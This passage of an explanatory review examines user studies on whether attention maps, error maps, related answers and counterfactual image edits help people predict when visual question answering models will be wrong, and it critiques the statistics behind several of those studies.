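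### The effect of instant feedback

| | Failure prediction | Answer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess every time | 58.29% (always "correct") | 13.4% (always "no") |
| Model's most common answer to each question | – | 31.43% |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| Workers with feedback in training | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Feedback on 50 images raised accuracy by 13.09 points in failure prediction and by 29.84 points in answer prediction. These are large gains from a few minutes of practice with no information about how the model works.

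Some of the 13-point gain in failure prediction may come from workers learning how hard their question is for the model, because each worker saw only one question. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model is right on 90% of images for "Is it raining?" and on 30% for "What time is it?" Always guessing "right" would average 60% over the two questions. Workers who learned only whether the model usually gets their question right would always say "right" for the first question and "wrong" for the second. They would average 80% without being able to tell which images the model fails on. Their normalised accuracy would be only 50% on each question, but the figures in the table are plain accuracy.

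The answer-prediction result is stronger evidence that people learned something about individual images. Workers who received feedback scored almost 20 points higher than they would have by always giving the model's most common answer to their question. With "What time is it?", for example, they learned that the model tends to answer with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time, and which kinds of scene lead to which answer.

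The kind of practice also affected how well workers predicted the model's answers. In 2017, Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained another 14 workers with montages of 4 to 16 images for which the model had given the same answer. This made the pattern easy to see, and the workers guessed 68.7% of the answers correctly during training, compared with 49.3% for workers who trained on single images. But when both groups were tested on single images, the montage group scored 41.6% and the other group 51.1%. The researchers suspect that looking for what the images in a montage had in common distracted workers from the details of each one.

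### Adding the displays

Workers in the other conditions saw one of three displays next to the image and question. The first was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most probable answers. The bars weren't labelled with the answers, so workers could see how strongly the model favoured its top answer but not what that answer was. The second display showed one heatmap over the image and another over the words of the question, with a colour legend. The third was a Grad-CAM map for the model's most probable answer.

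The 2018 experiment also varied whether workers saw the display in training, in testing or in both. A display in training might teach people what the model responds to, which they could remember later without the display. During testing, the display can act as a signal about one particular answer, as it would in a product.

None of the displays made a statistically significant difference to either task, regardless of when workers saw them. In the 2017 version, workers who saw displays were slightly worse at predicting answers than workers who received only feedback.

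All the display groups in the 2017 version also received instant feedback, so the comparison measures what a display adds for people who are already learning the model's habits. It doesn't measure how a display affects someone who has never seen the model make a mistake, as is true of most people opening an app for the first time. The researchers left that test for later.

The researchers offer an explanation for the lack of improvement. When they tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "overfit" to the displays and see patterns that might not exist. In machine learning, a model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples that don't hold for new ones.

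A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen to a person. Suppose a worker notices 20 features of the heatmaps, such as a bright spot near the centre or two separate blobs, each present in half the maps and unrelated to whether the model is right. On average, each feature would match the model's successes and failures on 25 of the 50 training images, but the best-matching of the 20 would typically fit about 32 by luck. A worker who relied on that feature in the test would do no better than guessing.

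The workers' comments suggest that some of them tried out theories. One guessed that the model succeeded when it could see the animal's face, and another that it picked the brightest colour in the picture. A worker who had seen a display said that the model could look at the right spot and still be wrong, and found "no rhyme or reason to guessing correctly".

### What automatic detectors found in the same states

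Perhaps the displays didn't help because the model's internal states contain nothing useful about its errors. For comparison with the workers' scores, Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave various internal states to automatic failure detectors. The table below also includes a detector from the 2017 version that used only the question and image.

| What the detector had | Accuracy at failure prediction |
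|---|---|
| Nothing (always "correct") | 58.29% |
| Top answer's probability, or the entropy of all 1,000, with a simple threshold | 60% |
| Five highest outputs | 61.43% |
| General features of the question and image | 65% |
| Grad-CAM map and question | 73.14% |
| All 1,000 answer probabilities | 81% |

The 81% score came from a small neural network that took the model's full list of probabilities as input. So the internal states contain useful information about errors, but the confidence bars left most of it out. Even an automatic detector with roughly the same information as the bars scored only 3 points above the baseline, so it is not surprising that people got little out of the bars.

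The full list also identifies the possible answers, because each of the 1,000 positions stands for a particular one. The network could therefore learn that "2" is a risky answer and that some other answer is usually safe. It could also tell roughly what kind of question the model was answering, because high values for "yes" and "no" indicate a yes/no question. Workers got none of this information because the bars had no labels. That may explain much of the gap between 61.43% and 81%, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this information from that of the model's uncertainty.

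The Grad-CAM figure fits less well with the idea that people simply lacked information. A detector given the map and the question reached 73.14%, well above the 65% reached with general features of the question and image. This suggests that the maps held some useful information that workers did not use. However, the detector handled all seven questions, so some of its accuracy may have come from differences in how often the model gets each one wrong. Workers who received feedback could learn, without any map, whether the model usually got their own question wrong.

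Chandrasekaran and colleagues decline to compare people with machines from these figures. The detectors in the 2017 version trained on about 81,000 examples, while people had 50. Workers who got feedback but saw no display scored 75.75%, higher than every detector except the one given all 1,000 probabilities, but this is weak evidence about who would do better with equal practice.

A footnote to the 2017 version suggests a more practical approach, showing users the 81% detector's score. Users would then not have to interpret the internal states themselves. Researchers have since trained similar detectors, or probes, on the hidden vectors of current models.

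### How strong is the null result?

Each comparison used few workers, although the experiment as a whole was large. According to the 2017 version, two workers did each combination of task, question and condition, so each average comes from 14 people. However, the 28 workers it reports for the feedback comparison would allow only half as many per average. The 2018 experiment had 280 workers but more conditions. If the workers were evenly divided, each question in each task had 20 workers to cover every combination of feedback, display and timing.

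To see what this means, suppose the workers' test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. That is a plausible figure, because with 50 test images luck alone produces a spread of about 6 points, and people and questions differ as well. The difference between the averages of two groups of 14 then has a standard error of

10 × √(1/14 + 1/14) ≈ 3.8 points

Under these assumptions, an experiment would detect a true effect of 13 points, like feedback's effect on failure prediction, about nine times out of ten. It would detect an effect of 5 points only about one time in four. The result is therefore good evidence that the displays helped less than feedback did, but weak evidence that they did not help at all. To support the stronger conclusion, *Replication of null results* recommends methods such as equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is smaller than a chosen size.

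The error bars in the 2017 charts are 95% confidence intervals, and those for the displays overlap with those for feedback alone. The overlap doesn't rule out a difference. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives the example of two averages whose intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, overlap even though a direct test of the difference gives P = 0.03, which is significant by the usual standard.

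Small effects are difficult to detect even in more controlled experiments. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran prediction tests on models that classify text and tables, with 32 trained students and over 2,100 responses. When they grouped the results by data type, their 95% intervals extended about 9 to 13 points on either side of each estimated effect. Two of the explanation methods raised accuracy on tables by about 5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

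Hase and Bansal also criticise earlier studies, including the 2018 experiment, for using the same items for explanation and prediction, because an explanation can then reveal the model's output. But this would make the displays look more helpful than they are, so it can't account for a null result. And anyone who wants to judge a particular answer needs a display for that answer. Hase and Bansal add that no earlier study had a baseline in which people saw the same examples without explanations. This seems unfair to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, whose feedback-only group was close to such a baseline.

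The choice of model and images also limits the result. All the figures come from one model with strong tendencies, which may have made practice unusually effective. In informal trials, the researchers found that people's performance carried over to another VQA model, but they give no figures. Most of the questions in the answer prediction task made no sense for the image, and a heatmap may be less informative when the question is about something missing from the image, such as an umbrella. Failure prediction avoided this problem, and the displays made no significant difference there either.

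Attention maps also failed to help people predict a different model, the small transformer in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*. People correctly predicted whether it would be right 57.18% of the time without maps and 56.87% with them. The paper found a likely reason by comparing the model's maps with maps of where people looked to answer the questions. The average correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. Users tended to trust the model when its attention was in a sensible place, which happened almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Some later studies, including this one, got better results with other displays.

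Prediction is also only a stand-in for what users do with a model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) still uses the method to test explanations that language models write about themselves. But Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found that results from such tests may not carry over to real decisions. Their participants worked with a simulated AI system that judged whether meals were high in fat. People preferred and trusted explanations that gave examples of similar meals when they had to predict the system's decision, but lists of ingredients when they had to make the decision themselves with its advice. In the second task, they were still better at recognising the system's errors with the examples.

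*Towards natural human-AI interactions in vision and language* (Chandrasekaran, 2019), a dissertation by the 2018 experiment's first author, reports evidence that explanations can help lay people work with a neural network towards a shared goal.

The workers in 2018 also had to interpret the displays without knowing the model's answer, so they could not compare the two. Suppose the question is about the color of a man's shirt, but the heatmap highlights his hat. A user who also sees the answer "red" can check whether the hat is red and, if it is, suspect that the model gave the color of the hat instead.

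## Later prediction experiments: more displays and maps of likely error

The displays in the 2018 experiment were simple, and richer ones might do better. Two later studies, by teams that shared several members, tested this. In the first, people who saw displays were better at recognising when a VQA model would be wrong, although the statistics overstate how certain this is. In the second, attention maps again made no difference, but maps that mark likely errors raised accuracy by about three points.

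### More displays, six groups

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) ran a failure-prediction experiment with 90 participants in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*. Their model has much the same design as Kazemi and Elqursh's. This experiment was separate from the one by Alipour, Ray and colleagues on what users think the model can do.

One group saw the ordinary attention map. A second group saw the same map and could then redraw it. A third saw "object attention", which highlights whole objects instead of patches of the grid. The researchers made these maps partly with an added network that outlines objects, but the VQA model still used its grid to answer, without any input from that network.

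A fourth group saw "semantic" explanations, which combined three displays. All three drew on Visual Genome, a dataset of photographs in which people have boxed and named objects, described regions in short phrases and recorded how objects relate. The first display showed the five boxes with the highest average attention from the model. The second was a scene graph, a diagram of relations such as "man wearing hat", limited to the objects that received the most attention. The third was a written explanation that the software assembled from people's descriptions of the most attended regions. A fifth group saw every display, and a control group saw none.

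| Group | Participants | Trials | Trials per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display (control) | 15 | 4,124 | 275 |
| Attention map | 15 | 1,826 | 122 |
| Attention map that users redraw | 15 | 1,021 | 68 |
| Boxes, scene graph and text | 15 | 1,261 | 84 |
| Object attention | 15 | 1,435 | 96 |
| All displays | 15 | 846 | 56 |

Each participant did as many trials as they could in an hour. The display groups alternated between blocks of five trials with displays and five without. In a trial with displays, participants first rated how helpful each display was and then predicted whether the model would be right. After every prediction, all participants, including the control group, saw the correct answer, the model's five most probable answers and its confidence.

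The 3,969 image-question pairs included no yes/no or counting questions, because the researchers wanted less obvious answers. This also removed questions that a participant could do well on just by knowing that the model often answers "2".

### Better at spotting errors

Alipour and colleagues compared the groups with a chi-squared test, which checks whether their splits between correct and incorrect predictions differ by more than chance would explain. The difference was significant when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) and across all trials (p = 0.0001). When the model was right, the difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.061).

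An improvement on wrong answers alone could mean that the displays only made people more suspicious, since someone who predicts failure more often will catch more failures even without any skill. In that case, accuracy on the right answers should fall. There was no significant change in that accuracy, but the p value was 0.061, so a real change is quite possible.

The bigger problem is that a chi-squared test treats all 10,513 predictions as independent, and they came from only 90 people. If a few participants in one group happen to be good at the task, each of them adds dozens of good predictions, and their group's display looks effective. Statisticians allow for this with a correction called the design effect:

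1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials per person, about 117 on average, and ρ measures how much one person's results resemble each other. If participants' underlying accuracy averages 65%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between people, then ρ is about 0.04 and the design effect is about 6. In that case, the 10,513 predictions would contain as much information as about 1,700 independent ones, and a p value of 0.0001 for a difference between two groups would become about 0.11. The result for wrong answers might survive this correction because its p value was even lower, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it looks.

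The groups also differed in how long they spent on each question. If everyone used the full hour, control participants took about 13 seconds per trial, and those who saw all the displays took just over a minute. People who study and rate several explanations also spend longer looking at the photograph, and they may notice a difficulty that a hurried participant misses. A fairer control group would have rated an uninformative picture for the same length of time. But the control group also had far more practice, with about 275 rounds of feedback per person, which should have made the displays look less helpful.

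The alternating blocks allow a better comparison because each participant did trials both with and without displays. Alipour and colleagues report that participants made more progress in the blocks with displays, but they give no statistical test of the difference.

It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from the model's internal states. People made the boxes, scene graphs and descriptions, and the model's attention only selected among them. For a user's new photograph, a product would have to generate this material automatically, and would make errors in doing so. But the annotations can't explain the whole result, because the groups that saw only attention maps also did better than the control group.

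Participants who saw all the displays were no more accurate than the other groups that saw displays. In interviews, some said there was too much information, and others said the displays contradicted each other. An attention map can easily highlight a man's hands, for example, while the retrieved description is about his shirt.

Participants' ratings of the displays were a poor measure of how much the displays helped them. Higher ratings went with better predictions when the model was right, but with worse predictions when it was wrong. Both results make sense if people find a map helpful when it highlights a sensible region and then predict that the model will be right. The study's abstract describes ratings as strongly correlated with prediction accuracy, which is misleading because the correlation reverses for wrong answers, the ones users most need to catch.

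### Letting users redraw the attention

The group that could redraw attention maps made a prediction from the model's own map and saw whether the model was right. They then painted a new map over the photograph. The software replaced the model's attention weights with the painted ones and reran the rest of the model to get a second answer.

In Kazemi and Elqursh's design, the model averages its region vectors using the attention weights, so changing the weights changes the average. For example, a photograph might show a man in a red hat and a blue shirt, with the question "What colour is his shirt?" In this example, with invented numbers, the hat region has a value of 5 for redness and 0 for blueness, and the shirt region has 0 for redness and 5 for blueness.

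| | Weight on hat | Weight on shirt | Redness of the average | Blueness of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own attention | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| After the user redraws it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

If the answer changes from "red" to "blue", the user has found the cause of the error. If it stays "red", the error must have another cause, perhaps in how the model processed the question. Users can't tell these two cases apart with an ordinary attention map.

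The participants who did the redrawing felt more confident in their first predictions than the other display groups, but were less accurate. A display that raises confidence without raising accuracy makes trust calibration worse. As possible reasons for the result, Alipour and colleagues suggest that one round of redrawing per question may be too little, and that redrawing affects only the image features, while many errors come from the question.

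A later experiment with bird photographs also found no clear benefit. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always*, used a classifier that identifies the species by matching patches of the photograph to patches in its training images. The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, saw the classifier's answer with five matching examples and had to accept or reject the answer, which was wrong half the time. In some sessions, they could also choose which of 49 patches the classifier should use and see whether its answer changed.

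Participants judged 72.68% of answers correctly with the fixed explanation and 73.57% when they could steer the attention. They correctly rejected about 60% of wrong answers in both cases. The study is too small to rule out a modest effect. If the reported spread refers to the 70 batches of 20 decisions, the true effect of steering could be from about 5 points worse to 6 points better.

Participants' decisions did depend on whether the classifier changed its answer after they chose new patches. When the classifier was right, they judged 90.80% of its answers correctly if it kept the same answer and 75.21% if it changed. When it was wrong, they judged only 52.55% correctly if it kept the same answer and 65.43% if it switched to the correct species. Participants treated an unchanged answer as a sign that the classifier was right, which misled them when it was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also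 note that most birds were large and near the centre, so the classifier's attention rarely needed correcting. Photographs of crowded scenes might give users more to correct.

### The right place and the wrong answer

If people trust a model when it attends to a sensible part of the image, they may be misled when it does so but answers wrongly. To measure how often this happens, researchers need a record of where a sensible person would look.

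Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected "human attention maps" from about 800 crowd workers. Each worker saw a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and dragged the mouse over the photograph to sharpen it. Workers were told to sharpen only as much as somebody else would need to answer the question. The sharpened regions formed the map.

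The researchers first tried hiding the answer, but workers tended to stop too early. Asked how many players were visible, a worker might sharpen two, answer "2" and miss the third. The researchers compared the versions by having other people answer the questions from the partly sharpened photographs. These people scored 75.2% with photographs sharpened by workers who did not know the answer, 78.7% with those sharpened by workers who did, and 80.0% with the original photographs. The full dataset, VQA-HAT, has human attention maps for 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions.

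To compare a model's map with a person's, Das and colleagues reduce both to a 14 × 14 grid, rank the 196 cells from most to least attention and correlate the two rankings. The usual formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of cell i and n is the number of cells. The result is 1 when the rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. (This ρ has nothing to do with the one in the design effect.)

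| Map compared with a person's map | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 |
| Prediction of where people look without any question | 0.497 |
| Artificial map that is brightest in the centre | 0.458 |
| Attention map from the model by Lu and colleagues | 0.264 |
| Random map | 0.000 |

Workers in the 2018 experiment judged the model by Lu and colleagues and saw the same type of attention map. A blob in the middle of the picture matched human attention better than this map did. This counts less against the map than it may seem to, because people tend to ask about things in the centre of a photograph. When Das and colleagues left out the human maps that resembled a central blob, the model's correlation fell to 0.114, but this was still higher than the −0.063 for the prediction of where people look without a question.

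Rank correlation is also a crude measure of what a user sees, because it counts every cell equally, including the dim ones that nobody looks at. If a map gave the ten cells covering the relevant object the same top ranks that people did, but ordered the other 186 cells at random, it would score only about 0.15, even though a user would see a bright spot in the right place.

The small transformer mentioned earlier comes from *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021), which used this dataset. The model's attention maps matched human attention about equally well for right and wrong answers (0.32 and 0.31), so participants who trusted relevant-looking attention had almost no basis for telling the two apart. The measure is crude, and a difference in the few brightest cells might barely show up in the average. But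 the maps didn't improve participants' predictions, which suggests that no such difference was easy to see.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) tested four VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5, on questions about text in photographs, using a dataset that marks the box containing each answer. They compared the attention inside that box with the average for other boxes of the same size. In most layers, the correct box got more attention than average, and the difference was about as large when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly.

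In another experiment, they gave each VLM an enlarged crop of the correct box along with the whole photograph. For text covering less than 0.5% of the photograph, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 39.38% to 69.95%. So the model had often found the text but answered wrongly because it couldn't read it. An attention map can't show whether the model could read the highlighted text.

VLMs can also answer wrongly when they attend to the right part of an image. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B attends to the legs of a three-legged animal but still miscounts them, apparently because it relies on what it has memorised about animals. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that the deeper layers of several VLM families favour the regions people marked as evidence, whether the answer is right or wrong.

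Scattered attention is also an unreliable sign that an answer is wrong. Mann and colleagues found it in about 22% of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers. Most of these were to questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?", which don't depend on any single part of the image.

### How an error map works

Ray and colleagues wanted a display that would warn users when the model attends to the right region but is likely to process it incorrectly. Their "error map" highlights the regions that contribute to a prediction that the model will fail.

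To make a map of likely error, the researchers first run the VQA model on many questions with known answers and record which ones it gets wrong. They then train a second network on these results to estimate the probability that the model will answer a new question incorrectly. Finally, they apply Grad-CAM to this second network in the usual way, except that the calculation starts from the predicted failure score instead of the score of an answer such as "red".

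A region is bright on the error map if the features there raise the predicted chance of failure. Suppose the second network has learned that the VQA model often misreads small print. For the question "What does the sign say?", the attention map would highlight the sign because the model relies on it, and the error map would highlight it too because the model will probably misread it.

On the web page *Attention and Error Map Visualization*, Ray and colleagues explain how to read the two maps together. The answer is usually wrong if the error map strongly highlights the region the model is attending to, and usually right if the error map is blank or highlights somewhere else. Attention to a clearly irrelevant place is itself a warning. In one example, the model is asked "what color is the table", attends to the food on the table, and answers "brown" when the table is white.

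Error maps, like other heatmaps, can mislead if the software stretches each one to full brightness. The maps on the web page avoid this because the researchers multiplied each one by the predicted probability of failure, so a map is dim when that probability is low. They had not done this for the maps in the paper.

### A three-point gain

| Participants' correct predictions | |
|---|---|
| All answers, no display | 57.18% |
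| All answers, attention maps | 56.87% |
| All answers, attention maps and error maps | about 60% |
| Model wrong: without error maps → with them | 49.31% → 60.42% |
| Model right: without error maps → with them | 64.02% → 59.53% |

With error maps, participants became more suspicious of the model overall, which explains why they did worse when it was right. They also got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Without the maps, they expected the model to be right on 64% of its right answers and 51% of its wrong ones, a gap of 13 points. With the maps, the figures were 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points. Normalised accuracy rose from 56.7% to 60.0%.

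The abstract gives a much larger figure, "an expected 30%" improvement over the baselines, which doesn't follow in any obvious way from the participants' scores. The overall gain is about 3 points, or 5% of the original score. On wrong answers alone, it is 11 points, or 23%. Participants' accuracy above the 50% that guessing would achieve went from 6.87 points with attention maps to about 10, an increase of about 45%.

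The word "expected" suggests that the 30% comes from the study's simulated measure of helpfulness, not its participants. This measure is meant to save researchers from running a user study for every new map. It scores an attention map by its similarity to human attention when the model's answer is right, and by whether the map points to the error-prone regions when the answer is wrong. XAITK's *Generating Error Maps and Evaluating Attention and Error Maps*, the page for the study's software in a toolkit for explainable AI, reports only a rise from 57% to 60%. It describes users' accuracy in predicting correctness as the gold standard, which the simulated measure can't replace.

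A difference this small is also hard to establish. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 57% to 60%, an experiment needs about 4,200 predictions in each group if the predictions are independent, and more if each participant makes many of them.

The benefit also depends on how often the model is wrong. The table implies that the model failed on nearly half of the test questions. Suppose people used the same error maps with a model that is right 80% of the time, and their accuracy on right and wrong answers stayed the same. Out of 100 answers, they would catch about 12 of the 20 wrong ones, compared with 10 without the maps, but recognise only 48 of the 80 right ones, compared with 51. Their overall accuracy would fall from 61% to 60%. The maps stop improving overall accuracy once the model is right about 71% of the time. Above that, they are worth having only if missing a wrong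 answer does more harm than doubting a right one.

### Would the detector's verdict have been enough?

An error map turns a single number, the predicted probability of failure, into a picture that the user has to interpret. Showing the number would be simpler. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggested something similar in 2017, and *Attention and Error Map Visualization* contains enough information to estimate how well showing the number might work.

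The page lists 100 randomly chosen questions with the model's answer, the correct answer and the second network's prediction of whether the model would fail. If "black and white" counts as a match for "black white", the model was right on 55 questions and wrong on 45. The network correctly predicted success on 46 of the 55 right answers and failure on 27 of the 45 wrong ones. A user who followed its predictions would have had a normalised accuracy of 72%, compared with 60% for the participants who saw error maps. With only 100 questions, the network's true figure could be anywhere from 63% to 80%, and these may not be the questions that participants judged. Even so, participants seem to have missed some of the information about likely errors that the network put into the maps.

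The network's verdicts depended heavily on the type of question. It accepted the model's answers to all 41 ordinary yes/no questions, although 12 were wrong, and flagged the answers to all 14 questions about colour, although half were right. For these questions, its verdicts amount to a rule of trusting yes/no answers and doubting answers about colour, which a user could quickly learn without the network. On the remaining 45 questions, it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones and gave the correct verdict on 37.

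Maps may sometimes reveal errors that the verdict alone misses. In two examples selected by Ray and colleagues, the model was wrong but the network predicted it would be right. When asked "is this a parking lot", the model attended to a car and not to the parking lines. When asked whether some people were playing on the same team, it didn't attend to the people. The attention map might have made a user suspicious in both cases. But these are selected examples, and testing whether maps help in general would mean comparing people who see only the verdict with people who also see the maps.

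Users might not follow a prediction of failure even if they had one. They may well accept an answer that looks sensible despite seeing "73% chance of failure" beside it. A map that shows where the problem lies might be more persuasive. That would be an advantage of error maps, but a separate one from giving users more information.

### Why these results differ from the 2018 result

Ray and colleagues found that attention maps alone didn't help, which matches the 2018 result. Their gain came from adding the output of a network that had learned from the model's past mistakes. None of the displays in the 2018 experiment contained that information. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the regions that supported the model's top answer, however likely that answer was to be wrong.

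The 2018 experiment does conflict with the results of Alipour and colleagues, whose participants did better with displays that included ordinary attention maps. The conflict may come partly from the statistical methods. The 2018 experiment compared workers' average scores, while Alipour and colleagues tested thousands of predictions as if each came from a different person, which makes a small difference much more likely to count as significant.

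The questions also differed. In 2018, each worker saw only one question, and a display may have added little once they had learned from feedback how often the model answered it correctly. The participants in 2020 faced nearly 4,000 combinations of image and question, with the easy yes/no questions removed. They could learn less from one question about the next, so a display had more chance to help.

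The 2018 experiment also reported only overall accuracy, which can hide an improvement in spotting errors. Ray and colleagues' error maps raised users' accuracy by 11 points when the model was wrong and lowered it by 4.5 points when the model was right. The model in the 2018 experiment was right on 58% of the failure-prediction questions, so a display with the same effect would have raised overall accuracy by about 2 points. With so few workers in each condition, the experiment would almost certainly not have detected that gain.

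## Experiments comparing internal states with examples of the model's behaviour

A display can show users how the model answers in other cases instead of showing its internal states. For example, a user who sees the model miscount the oranges in two photographs learns something about its counting without a heatmap. Two studies tested this approach. In the first, people who saw the model's answers to related questions did better than people who saw its attention maps, although the evidence for this difference is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. The second study used attention to choose which examples people saw, without showing them attention maps. Examples chosen with the model's own attention helped less than examples chosen with human attention.

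### Finding a secret photograph

In *Can You Explain That?*, Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) turned VQA into a guessing game like Twenty Questions. The software picks a secret photograph from a pool of 1,500 and mixes it with several similar ones. The player tries to identify it by typing questions about it, such as "How many people?", which the VQA model answers. Players start with 10 points, lose one for each question and score zero if they choose the wrong photograph.

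The model's mistakes make the game difficult. If it answers "5", it may have miscounted, so the photograph with five people in it isn't necessarily the right choice. Players therefore have to work out what the model would say about each photograph. This is close to answer prediction, except that players use their predictions to try to pick the right photograph.

In the controlled version, 69 crowd workers played 1,469 games with five photographs each, so a random guess would win 20% of the time. One group saw attention maps, both over a grid and over detected objects. Another saw five related questions with the model's answers. The software picked these questions from a VQA dataset because they were close in meaning to the player's own, leaving out near-paraphrases. A third group saw both displays and a fourth saw neither. The displays covered all five photographs, so they did not reveal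 the secret one.

In one example, the model's answers point to a photograph with a toilet. The fourth photograph has the most prominent one, but the display suggests that the model also detects a toilet in the fifth, perhaps because it misclassified a bathtub or sink. The player asks "is there a sink?" and then correctly chooses the fifth.

### Related answers and attention maps

Workers in the three display groups alternated between five games without their display and five games with it.

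| Display | Wins without it | Wins with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 64.92% | 66.67% | 1.75 points |
| Related questions and answers | 64.54% | 71.48% | 6.94 points |
| Both | 63.25% | 69.03% | 5.78 points |

Ray and colleagues report a significant effect for related answers (p = 0.0019) but not for attention maps alone (p = 0.1). These p values come from comparisons with a different baseline from the one in the table, a win rate of 61.15% that pools the first five games of all workers, including those who never saw a display. Related answers gained 10.33 points over that pooled baseline. If the four groups played about equally often, each display group played about 180 games with its display, and the 6.94-point difference in the table would have a p value of about 0.15.

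The two displays might also be equally good. Players' win rate was 4.8 percentage points higher with related answers than with attention maps, but with about 180 games per display, the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points either way. The result is a weak reason to prefer related answers.

The average score also rose with related answers, from 6.03 to 6.80, mostly because players won more often. The extra wins alone would have raised it to about 6.7. Ray and colleagues take the increase as a sign that players needed fewer questions.

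Related answers might work better because, as Ray and colleagues suggest, text is easier to interpret than a heatmap. The word "toilet" names an object the model predicts is in the photograph, while a bright spot on a bathtub only shows the player where the model found something relevant. Ray and colleagues also found that the quality of the related answers correlated slightly more strongly with whether the model's main answer was correct (0.37, compared with 0.33 for attention).

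### When displays helped and when they hurt

Three other workers rated how well each display fitted the question, the answer and the secret photograph. Players who saw poorly rated displays won less often than players who saw no display, perhaps because a bad display made them doubt a correct answer. Players who saw well-rated displays generally did not win more often than players who saw no display, except for related answers.

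Good displays helped most when the model's answers were mostly wrong. In these games, players who saw at least one good display won significantly more often than players without displays (p = 0.013). A single good display could show players which answer to rely on or prompt them to ask a better question. But Ray and colleagues sorted the games by display quality afterwards, so the games with a good display may have been easier in other ways.

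Players also rated the displays before they knew whether they had won. Those who said a display was "helping a lot" won more often. The ratings may partly reflect how well the game was going, because a player who has already ruled out four photographs is likely to rate the display highly.

In a separate version, players could choose whether to see displays, but lost two extra points for each one. About 60 people in six teams competed for cash prizes, with 20 photographs per game. They won 47% of the 157 games in which they used at least one display and 28% of the 49 in which they used none.

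This 19-point difference is much larger than any in the controlled version, but here the players chose whether to use the displays. They used them in 61% of games in the first half of the competition and 91% in the second half. About 40 of the 49 games without displays therefore came from the first half, when players had less practice. Longer games also gave players more chances to use a display, so a game lost through quick guessing was more likely to count as one without displays. The result mainly shows that players thought the displays were worth what they had to give up to see them.

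### Removing objects from a photograph

In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021) showed users how a model's answer changed when part of the image was removed. The software selected a box covering 10% to 20% of the photograph, and a generative network filled it with a plausible background. Researchers call such edited images counterfactuals because they test how the model would answer if the image were different. The VQA model was a small transformer with the same design as the one in the error-map study.

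In one example, the question is "What sport is being played?" and the model correctly answers "tennis". The software then removes the racket, and the model answers "baseball", although nothing in the edited photograph suggests baseball. The user learns that the answer "tennis" depended heavily on the racket. If the user instead saw a real photograph of a baseball game, which the model also calls "baseball", they would think better of the model, because it would seem able to tell the two sports apart.

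In the first experiment, users saw a photograph with the model's answer and predicted whether the answer would change if the software removed a particular part of the photograph. Their normalised accuracy was 61.30% without examples and 66.98% when they had first seen the model's answers for two other edited versions of the same photograph.

The examples helped least when the test removed the part of the image that people consider most relevant to the question. Accuracy then rose by about 3 points, compared with 8 to 10 points when the test removed other parts. Users can often guess that removing the key object will change the answer. The examples can also reveal that removing an apparently irrelevant object changes the answer, which is harder to guess.

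### Predicting success on a new photograph

The second experiment was closer to ordinary use. Users saw the model's answer to a question about one photograph, then predicted whether it would answer the same question correctly for a different photograph. Before predicting, all groups except one saw two more examples of the model's answers, while the remaining group saw only the first answer.

| Extra examples | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Normalised accuracy |
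|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.42% | 45.60% | 58.01% |
| Random photographs and questions | 78.26% | 46.30% | 62.28% |
| Edits guided by human attention | 73.14% | 54.48% | 63.81% |
| Edits guided by the model's attention | 77.16% | 42.81% | 59.98% |
| Other real photographs, same question | 85.88% | 43.84% | 64.86% |

Alipour and colleagues give no significance tests for these figures. Each user made 20 predictions, which implies about 280 users in each of the first four groups and 128 in the last. If each person's predictions are as weakly correlated as in the earlier design-effect example (ρ = 0.04), a difference between two of the larger groups must exceed about 2.3 points to be significant.

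By that standard, even random examples helped, with a gain of 4.3 points over no extra examples. Edits guided by human attention also beat edits guided by the model's attention by 3.8 points. But the human-guided edits beat random examples by only 1.5 points, so the experiment doesn't establish Alipour and colleagues' conclusion that controlled edits teach users more than random examples.

Users who saw edits guided by human attention recognised 54% of the model's wrong answers, about 8 points more than users who saw random examples. But they also recognised about 5 points fewer of its right answers, so much of the difference came from users being more suspicious of the model's answers in general. These edits would be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

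Users shown real photographs had the highest normalised accuracy, but they had a different mix of test questions. The model answered 64% of their questions correctly, compared with 52% to 54% for the other groups. These users were very good at predicting when the model would be right, but no better than the group without extra examples at predicting when it would be wrong. They may have mostly learned from the photographs that the model can do the task.

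### Why the model's attention was a poor guide

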